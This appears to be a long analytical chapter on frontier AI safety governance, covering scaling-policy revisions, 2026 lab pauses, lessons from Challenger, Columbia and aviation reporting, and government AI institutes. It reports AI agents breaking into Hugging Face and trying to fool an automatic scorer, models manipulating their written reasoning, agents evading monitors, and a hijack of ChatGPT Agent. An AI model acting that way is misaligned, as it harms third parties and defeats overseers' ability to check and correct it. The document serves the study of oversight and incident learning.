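Some of Anthropic's early rules turned out to be bad. Its first policy required tests every three months, which led teams to test often instead of improving the tests. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late and then extended the interval to six months. It had also promised that its tests would include a safety margin, but nobody knew how to measure that margin. Anthropic disclosed these lapses itself and judged that they posed minimal risk. Following such rules exactly would have taken time without making anyone much safer.

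Even a carefully written threshold can be hard to apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds for automated research is a doubling of the rate of AI progress. If AI normally improves by a factor of 9 in a year, a doubled rate would mean two years' progress in one, or a factor of 81. In July 2026 the company clarified how the threshold applies when AI only prevents a slowdown. Suppose progress would have slowed to a factor of 3 without help from AI, but AI keeps it at 9. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though AI has doubled the rate, because it argues that the trend might continue instead of accelerating. That is a reasonable reading of a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but AI could be doing much of the research before the threshold applies.

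Revising a rule looks worse when the rule is about to become hard to meet. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed the theft of models by sophisticated insiders from the threats its next security standard had to cover. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The company said that the dangers at this level came mainly from large numbers of users, so the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. That may be right, but outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic made the change for this reason or because the release was close.

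In February 2026 Anthropic said it was finding it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated research, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Given its size, the rewrite was probably under way long before that statement, and Anthropic had already started writing extra risk reports for its newest models so that it would not have to rely on those assessments alone.

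California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change to their framework within 30 days, with a justification. The law therefore lets a company weaken a threshold as long as it explains why. Labs could make revisions more credible by scheduling them well away from launches and by stating what the old rule would have required for the models they already have. An outside reviewer could then check whether better science or a missed deadline had prompted the change.

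### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped using its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It later paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. The new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors, and the company said the security changes had been very costly and had delayed its research.

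Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety" (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The word "felt" suggests a judgement more than a rule. The same week, Anthropic said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

OpenAI's pause covered only certain runs and did not slow all of its research. In mid-August, the number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Some of these experiments were probably small, but a company can still truthfully announce a pause while much of its work speeds up.

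Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *An Alien Mind* on 6 September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce those standards on every developer.

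Pachocki bases this partly on a weakening safeguard. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out before they act, but this is becoming less reliable because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any. He thinks the strongest argument for speed is that the world needs powerful AI to defend itself against other AI. He accepts this as a reason to keep building such systems, but not as "an excuse for recklessness".

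The essay appeared three days after Astra's release. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* pointed out that, on the same day, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Pachocki writes that OpenAI is working towards AI that improves itself because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he doubts that greatly accelerating AI research is right for the field as a whole.

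A lab that slows down alone has to hope that others will follow. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would make their response automatic. If a model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause the relevant work, and other developers would learn of the finding and pause related work too. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The simplest version of the scheme is voluntary and relies on public pressure.

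When Anthropic announced its pause in general releases on 30 November, it also disclosed that it had postponed pretraining, the first and longest part of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects it from theft. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half of the lead.

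Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to projects such as alignment. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones. This waiting period is a rule set in advance, and it gives testers time to find faults before a model can pass them on to its successors.

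Anthropic's shares jumped on the news that it had delayed the release of its next AI model, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that investors always punish caution.

Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

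No published threshold appears to have required Anthropic's delay. The company had clarified in April that it was free to pause whenever it thought fit, and it used that freedom. A lab can be more careful than its own rules require, but outsiders cannot know when it will be. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported that in October the company promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date. Anthropic plans to start training the delayed model the same month, so it has a chance to write down beforehand what would make it stop.

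## Learning from near misses and accidents

The tester's lab might launch the model after all, and over the next month the model might evade the monitor eleven times without doing any harm. Each evasion would be a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Staff could conclude that the monitor is weak, or that evasion doesn't matter much. NASA faced the same kind of choice over faults in its space shuttles, and twice it accepted the more comfortable conclusion, that the faults didn't matter much.

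### Challenger

The shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint, but the cold had stiffened them. Kroll and colleagues note that some people at NASA and its contractors already knew about the danger.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traced how NASA came to accept damage to the O-rings that sealed the joints in the shuttle's boosters. The designers had assumed that hot gas would never damage the rings, but it did on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, tested rings with deeper damage and found that they still sealed, so they judged some erosion acceptable. In January 1985 gas blew past a ring, and that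 April it burned through one and damaged the backup. NASA then made the problem a formal constraint on launches, but the manager of its booster project waived the constraint before every later flight, including Challenger's last.

Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People see a departure from the design, nothing terrible follows, and they widen their idea of what is normal. Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, although many accounts had blamed them for knowingly breaking the rules to keep to a schedule. She also found that the engineers who opposed the last launch had accepted the damage on earlier ones.

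The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, was less forgiving. Officials had argued that a ring had a safety factor of three because it had eroded only a third of the way through. Feynman replied that the rings were not designed to erode, so "erosion was a clue that something was wrong".

On the evening before the Challenger launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA on a conference call not to launch with the booster's O-rings colder than 12°C (53°F), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA's managers objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers took a break of about half an hour, during which one executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then recommended the launch, although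 their engineers still opposed it. The senior NASA officials gave final approval without hearing about the argument.

Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later said that NASA had put them in the position of proving that the Challenger launch was unsafe. In earlier reviews, they had to prove that a launch was safe. When the evidence is incomplete, that shift in the burden of proof can be enough to reverse a decision.

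The engineers' case also looked weaker than it was, because they concentrated on flights with damaged rings, and one of those had launched in warm weather. The commission looked at all the flights. Rings had suffered heat damage on 3 of the 20 launches at 19°C (66°F) or warmer, and on all four of the colder ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

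(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003.

This is easy to calculate now, but the engineers had only a few hours to prepare their charts, and nobody on the call asked about the undamaged flights.

Feynman also asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers gave figures of around 1 in 100, and managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose one. It lost two in 135 flights. But NASA could not have settled the dispute from its flight record in January 1986, because even at 1 in 100 the shuttle had a 79 per cent chance of surviving its first 24 flights.

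### What NASA had not changed by 2003

NASA redesigned the joint that had failed on Challenger, and it never failed in the remaining 110 shuttle flights. After Columbia was lost in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the habits behind the decision to launch Challenger had persisted after the joint was fixed.

The shuttle's design rules did not allow debris to hit it. Yet foam had come off the fuel tank on more than 80 per cent of the 79 flights for which the board had pictures, and staff had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. When a piece hit one of the boosters in October 2002, managers did not class this as an anomaly that they had to resolve before flying again. They were under pressure to finish a stage of the space station by February 2004, and NASA had given them a screensaver that counted down to the date.

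After foam hit Columbia's wing, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared this with the teleconference before Challenger's launch. Once again, engineers had to show that something was unsafe before they could get the evidence they needed. The board concluded that NASA had not fixed the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger.

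### Why survival misleads

If a breach of a safeguard turns into a disaster one time in ten, the chance that five breaches in a row do no harm is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

If each breach has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, an organisation is in real danger, yet more often than not its first five breaches will be harmless. Over 20 breaches, the chance of at least one disaster is 88 per cent.

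The five harmless breaches are some evidence of safety. An executive might start out thinking it equally likely that such breaches are always harmless and that one in ten ends in disaster. After five harmless breaches, the executive should lower the probability of the second possibility from 50 to 37 per cent. That is a small drop, but most people would probably have stopped worrying by then.

Near misses are much more useful when a lab counts them to measure how often a safeguard fails. If a lab has five breaches in 100 launches and one in ten breaches would be disastrous, the risk of disaster is about 1 in 200 per launch. The lab can make that estimate without waiting for a disaster, although it has to estimate the one-in-ten figure separately.

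Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) tested how people respond to near misses. Participants, some of them from NASA, read about the manager of an unmanned space mission who had made questionable decisions. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third only luck saved it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and well above the one whose mission failed.

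In another of their experiments, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive on, even though everyone was told the same odds of damage. They seem to have felt safer without changing their estimate of the odds.

The wording of a near-miss report can affect how much care people take afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people became complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened, but took more care when they saw it as one that had almost happened. Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found that American airlines between 1990 and 2007 became safer after accidents and obviously dangerous near misses, but not after near misses with no clear sign of danger.

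So "eleven evasions, no harm" is a poor monthly summary for the tester's lab. Its staff would learn more if the lab wrote a sentence about each evasion, describing what the model could have done next and what, if anything, would have stopped it.

### Are some accidents unavoidable?

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow came to doubt that better management could prevent every such disaster. *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however hard people try to prevent it. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads before anyone can step in. An extra safeguard might not help, because it adds another part that can interact with the rest.

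Kroll and colleagues similarly point out that AI accidents can happen even when every component works as specified. They also criticise the habit of multiplying the small failure rates of individual components and then ignoring the resulting risk. If five barriers each fail independently one time in ten, all five fail together one time in 100,000. But if a single configuration error disables all of them one time in 1,000, the true risk is about 100 times higher.

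Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues at Berkeley were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant, which all did dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. Crews trained constantly and had people to spare, and in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who worked with Roberts, stressed that such organisations pay close attention to small failures. In one case, a seaman on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing a tool on the deck, where an engine might have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne planes to bases on land until someone found the tool, and commended the seaman in a ceremony the next day.

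The Berkeley group had picked organisations with good records, so luck may explain part of what they saw. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, looked for a fairer test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The United States had never had an accidental nuclear explosion or an accidental nuclear war, so its handling of nuclear weapons should have been a good case for the Berkeley view. Sagan found a long series of near misses in the archives. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong alarm rang, and pilots ran to their nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

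Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted this history better, partly because the military had often hidden or explained away its near misses and learned little from them. Still, the officer did stop the planes. La Porte answered that his group had described how some organisations do unusually well, and had never promised that this would last for ever. Both theories can be right, since good habits could make accidents much rarer without making them impossible.

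AI labs have the complexity Perrow describes, with thousands of agents sharing tools and computers. How tightly coupled they are depends on the activity. A lab can delay a launch by a month, but agents can do a great deal in the hour before anyone reads an alert, and nobody can recall a stolen model. A lab can loosen the coupling, as Anthropic does by waiting 14 days before using a new model to help improve later ones.

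AI labs lack the quick feedback that helps an aircraft carrier's crew, and they replace their models every few months. But they have a great advantage over the navy because they can keep a record of everything an agent wrote and did, and rerun the same situation hundreds of times.

### Getting people to report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controllers' clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

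The Federal Aviation Administration set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over as a neutral party. Its staff remove names from the reports and send out alerts about hazards. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Because reporting is voluntary, the reports can't show how often a problem occurs, but they can show that it exists, which is what the TWA crew needed to know.

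Blanket immunity would also protect reckless people. The psychologist James Reason helped to popularise "just culture", in which people can safely admit honest mistakes but still answer for gross negligence. One test for an honest mistake is whether another competent person in the same position might well have done the same. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that protected aviation staff who reported their own mistakes. Its air traffic controllers had been filing about 15 reports a year, and they filed 980 in the first year under the new rules, presumably because they were more willing to report and not because flying had become more dangerous.

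Someone still has to decide which mistakes were honest. If the employer decides, staff have to trust its judgement. OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it dismissed shows how hard that can be when staff can't see the evidence.

AI has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates airline accidents in the United States but neither writes the rules for airlines nor punishes them. Manufacturers and airlines help establish the facts, but the board draws the conclusions and publishes them. The law keeps those conclusions out of lawsuits for damages so that people can concentrate on the cause.

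### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. The activity leading to it began in May and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's internal tools raised an alert, and on 20 July, four days after the disclosure, staff found evidence that OpenAI's own agents were responsible. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

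In a 37-page report published in August, OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. For example, unintended communication between agents had risen sharply during training. OpenAI also explained that the agents had run without the safeguards it uses for public models, because this was an internal test.

This looks like the damage to the O-rings, except that NASA's engineers saw the damage, discussed it and accepted it, while OpenAI's staff may never have looked at the extra messages. If they did look, they could easily have taken the messages for normal behaviour, because OpenAI trains its agents to communicate. Better monitoring would help if nobody looked, but if staff saw the messages and accepted them, it would mostly show them more messages that they would also accept.

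METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, investigated the incident for OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the work of two METR employees and one from Redwood, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI. The company asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July and gave them about 1,300 records of what agents had done and written. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

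METR and Redwood concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, Forlini writes. This corrected many reports that had described an attempt to steal the test answers. A lab that responded only by hiding the answers would not have addressed the agents' main aim of fooling the scorer.

METR praised OpenAI's cooperation as an excellent precedent but wants independent investigations to go further. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests publishing basic facts sooner.

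An accident board would also decide for itself which weeks to examine, but here OpenAI chose them. OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents, which Forlini considers a notable omission, so outsiders can't tell how much those instructions contributed.

Besides the pauses in training, OpenAI extended monitoring across its research systems and watched the agents' written reasoning and tool use more closely. It also added faster ways to stop a test and strengthened the barriers between test models and the internet. Lawsuits and official inquiries followed.

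### Deadlines and counts

The EU code of practice sets deadlines for a developer's first report to the authorities about a serious incident:

| What the model was involved in | Report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of a model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
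| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The five-day limit starts when a developer learns that its model was involved, so a developer that monitors its models badly gets more time, and one that never finds out has no deadline. If the limit had applied to the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI would have had until 25 July, twelve days after the attack peaked. It disclosed the incident publicly well before then.

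The code addresses part of this problem. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, signatories recognise that evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident, so they need to keep records beforehand. They also recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". That should make reporting a little easier, but it gives much less protection than Danish controllers have. The tester's eleven harmless evasions would probably not count as serious incidents, so the lab could learn from them or ignore them without telling anyone.

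Public counts provide little information about near misses and accidents. Stanford University's AI Index reported 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, based on a database that relies heavily on news reports. ChatGPT's weekly users more than doubled over roughly the same period, so there may have been fewer incidents per user. Journalists may also have reported more incidents because they had become more interested in AI. A lab could produce a far more useful measure by, for example, counting how often agents evade monitoring per million hours of work, using the same definition for every model.

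### Can labs keep learning by trial and error?

David Robinson thinks frontier AI labs can no longer rely on trial and error. He worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped to draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). After resigning, he published an essay in The Atlantic in October 2026 called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

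Robinson criticises iterative deployment, which Fortune (2025) describes as releasing AI systems, learning from how people use them, and improving the safety measures. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports his argument that failures are inevitable under this approach and that the stakes rise as the technology becomes more capable. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a longer account of his essay, gives the example of OpenAI tightening its security after the Hugging Face incident, only for its defences to fail again soon afterwards. This time the monitoring raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and two and a half hours passed before someone ended the training run by hand.

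In *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026), Robinson says labs should work more like nuclear plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". He thinks one person's mistake should never be enough to cause a disaster. He wants labs to learn from industries that already know how to prevent this, and says he never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down. He also wants a new science that can ensure models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger systems.

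An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company also said it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. That same week, OpenAI had shelved the launch of a new version of Astra because the model failed the company's own safety tests.

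OpenAI's best evidence for learning by use comes from a model built for long tasks, which staff first used internally on a limited scale. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Planning alone might not have produced the same tests, and OpenAI found that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in actual use.

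OpenAI published this on 20 July, the day its staff found that their agents had attacked Hugging Face. The company concluded that the experience had reinforced the value of iterative deployment. But the experience involved a small group of internal users and a pause as soon as things went wrong, so it is much stronger evidence for cautious trials than for releasing a model to hundreds of millions of people.

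Trial and error can keep expected harm from rising only if the chance of a failure falls at least as fast as the harm it would do grows. Suppose a lab's first model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure that would do 1 unit of harm. With each generation, the lab learns enough to halve the chance, but the models become more capable and the harm triples. After five generations, the chance of failure is down to 0.3 per cent, but the harm is up to 243 units. The expected harm has risen from 0.1 to 0.76 units, even though the lab has learned from every mistake and its record looks better every year.

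If harm grew by only 50% each generation, expected harm would fall, and OpenAI's approach would be working. Nobody has measured either rate for AI. Robinson's argument depends on the belief that harm is growing faster. This is plausible, given the move from flattering chatbots to agents that break into other companies.

In a 2025 statement quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to outdated thinking. The company said that expecting a sudden leap to powerful AI had led it to treat the systems of the day with caution "disproportionate to their apparent power". Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. Brundage had worked on the release of GPT-2, which OpenAI published in stages, and he considered the staged release an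 early case of iterative deployment. He worried that the company was starting to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before holding anything back. Thiokol's engineers faced the same demand the night before Challenger's launch.

After Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators founded an institute that inspects their plants and circulates reports of mishaps, so that each plant can learn from trouble at the others. But the nuclear industry's approach has limits as a guide for AI labs. Engineers can calculate how a reactor will behave when a pump stops, but nobody can yet calculate what a new AI model will do when it gets a hard task and plenty of time. This makes it hard to design backup systems, because nobody can specify the fault they should guard against. That is presumably why Robinson asks for new science as well as old habits, but the science could take years, and a lab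 that waited for it while others went ahead would fall behind.

Robinson says his former colleagues are smart and try to make good choices, but are too rushed to consider major changes. He has concluded that the push for safety has to come from outside the companies.

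## How governments decide about frontier AI

Governments can make an AI company change course against its managers' wishes. But several features of government make good decisions harder to reach than in a lab.

Authority over frontier AI is divided among government offices. If the tester's lab told American officials about the eleven evasions, the report might go to a state emergency office, a federal standards agency and an intelligence agency, and perhaps none of them could order the lab to withdraw the model. Dividing authority protects people from one official's bad judgement, but it also lets each office assume that another is handling the problem.

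Officials also depend on companies for facts. The lab has the model, the test records and the people who understand both, so an agency that relies on the lab's goodwill for access has a reason not to annoy it. Secrecy can give officials more information, because a lab may tell an intelligence agency things it would never publish. But secrecy also means that few people can check the agency's reasoning, as happened with the intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons.

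Government staff leave, and elections replace their leaders. If 20 per cent of an agency's staff leave each year, only about half of those who learned from an incident are still there three years later (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). New leaders also inherit plans they did not help make, as Kennedy did with the Bay of Pigs.

Governments have to account for themselves more fully than companies do. When the official inquiry into Britain's handling of Covid-19 asked for ministers' WhatsApp messages, the Cabinet Office went to court in 2023 to withhold some of them, and lost. METR could not compel OpenAI to hand over records when it investigated the company's agents.

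### Why politicians under-invest in preparation

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American disaster spending with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster. On average, doubling relief payments before an election raised the party's vote share by about half a percentage point. Voters did not reward spending on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of it prevented about $15 of future damage.

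Suppose a disaster has a 2 per cent chance of happening in any year. The chance that it happens during a four-year term is

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 8 per cent.

A president who funds preparations therefore has about a 12 in 13 chance of leaving office before anyone sees them work. According to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021), preparedness received 3 per cent of federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010.

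Voters may be less short-sighted than this suggests. Route Fifty was reporting on research by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, who found that opposition to preparedness spending came from a lack of information about its advantages rather than a lack of experience of disasters. If so, a politician who explained the $15 might win some support.

The $15 is an estimate from past natural disasters, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI. The electoral problem could be worse for AI. Building a flood barrier at least creates jobs, but when a minister delays a useful model, people notice the loss at once and the minister can't show them that the delay prevented an accident.

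### Britain prepares for the wrong pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, has examined a government's decisions in unusual detail. Its first report, in July 2024, covered preparedness. Britain had planned mainly for influenza, using a 2011 strategy that nobody had updated. The planners assumed that a new virus would spread whatever anyone did, so they had worked out how to cope with many deaths but had thought much less about preventing them.

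The inquiry found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and didn't question it enough. It also found that advisers lacked the freedom to dissent and that "groupthink" often undermined their advice. The word is a little loose here, because Janis used it for groups that suppress their doubts to stay friendly, and many of these advisers may have had no doubts to suppress. They had similar training and had all prepared for flu, so they tended to make the same errors, and consulting more advisers like them would have helped little.

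In October 2016, more than 900 people from government and local services rehearsed a flu pandemic in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. It showed that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, and produced 22 recommendations. By June 2020, the government had completed eight of them. Some of the staff who should have worked on the rest had moved to planning for leaving the European Union without a deal.

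Hallett made ten recommendations, including a simpler structure, a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, outside red teams to challenge official advice, and an independent statutory body to assess preparedness. She called all ten reasonable and deliverable and promised to monitor them, according to REHIS, Scotland's environmental health institute. The government accepted most of the recommendations at least in part in January 2025 and held a large national exercise that autumn. It did not agree to the independent body, which would have been the hardest for ministers to ignore.

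### Decisions during the pandemic

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, published in November 2025, covered decisions by the governments in London, Edinburgh, Cardiff and Belfast. *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025) summarises the verdict as "too little, too late". It adds that the lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the four governments had done and failed to do.

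The inquiry called February 2020 a lost month. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair the government's emergency committee on the virus until 2 March, and he announced the first lockdown on 23 March. The inquiry cited modelling which suggests that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 of the first-wave deaths in England, or 48 per cent of them. *Covid Inquiry* (Dunton, 2025) reports that politicians and officials worked under "extreme pressure".

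A week matters so much because epidemics grow exponentially. If infections double every 3.5 days, they quadruple in a week, so a lockdown that stopped growth a week earlier would shrink the wave by three-quarters. The modelled effect is smaller, presumably in part because many people had begun to stay at home before the law required it. Nobody can test the modelled figure by experiment. But ministers who wait for certainty while a problem doubles twice a week are making a harmful choice, even if they feel they are postponing it.

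Ministers also had lopsided advice. SAGE, a scientific advisory group, gave them forecasts of infections and deaths, but no equivalent group modelled the effects on jobs or schooling, so they had to weigh detailed health figures against impressions of the economic and social harm. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 20th November 2025* (2025) reproduces a statement in which Keir Starmer, then prime minister, noted the inquiry's finding that advice had lacked proper economic and social modelling and acknowledged its conclusion that governments had repeated their mistakes.

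The inquiry also found that a toxic and chaotic culture around Johnson made getting good advice and decisions "more difficult than it had to be" and discouraged senior people from taking jobs at the centre of government (Markson, 2025, *Covid Inquiry*). The loudest people tended to get their way, and colleagues often ignored others, particularly women. The inquiry held Johnson and his chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, mainly responsible. Johnson dismissed the inquiry's report as incoherent.

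It is hard to say how many deaths this culture caused. All four governments acted too late in March 2020, although only Johnson's employed Cummings. The other three relied heavily on Johnson's government for information and leadership, so they shared its mistake. In *Module 2 Report*, Hallett welcomed the chance to compare the four, whose choices diverged later. In September 2020 SAGE advised a short lockdown to slow the second wave. Johnson's government rejected this, then imposed a lockdown in England on 5 November. Scotland quickly brought in strict local measures that autumn and avoided a national lockdown.

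The inquiry knew how the pandemic had turned out, which risks outcome bias. Its better criticisms rest on what people could have known at the time, such as the unfinished work from Cygnus and SAGE's advice in September. Patient Safety Learning's *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2025) lists open recruitment of experts to SAGE among the inquiry's 19 recommendations. This might bring in people who are less likely to make the same mistakes as each other.

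### Who advises governments on AI

In 2020 ministers could consult a long-established profession of epidemiologists, but governments have had to build their expertise on frontier AI since 2023, mostly in three bodies.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of | The science and technology ministry | The Commerce Department | The European Commission |
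| Size | Over 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year (2025) | Up to $10 million from Congress (2024) | About 125 staff (2025) |
| Technical pay | Up to about £145,000 (2025) | Ordinary federal ceiling just under $200,000 | Commission pay scales |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements | Can demand it |
| Power over a release | None | None of its own | Can restrict a model and fine its developer |

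These figures are a year or two old, and the sizes aren't strictly comparable, because the EU office does much more than test models.

The British institute has the strongest reputation for expertise. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter praised it in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code. They credited its fast hiring, unusually high pay for government, and in-house headhunters, who travelled to California. The institute had recruited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

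The institute can't block a model, but its tests can prompt official advice. On 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their risk from hacking, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test the institute had built. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that nobody had planted a flaw in the simulated network for the models to find. The NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to fix known faults within hours.

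The American centre began as the AI Safety Institute. Its first director left in February 2025, soon after a change of president. That June the new administration renamed it and made it industry's main contact for voluntary testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to give it access to major models before and after release, and this access has been useful to both sides. In 2025 its staff found a way to hijack OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

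The EU AI Office has the most formal power. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

The office may not have enough people to use these powers. In 2025 the code's chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and the whole team implementing the act to 200. They expected the strictest rules to cover between 5 and 15 companies. But the act presumes that these rules apply to any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would soon exceed that threshold. A unit of 100 could assign ten people to each of ten companies, but only one person to every three models if it had to watch 300.

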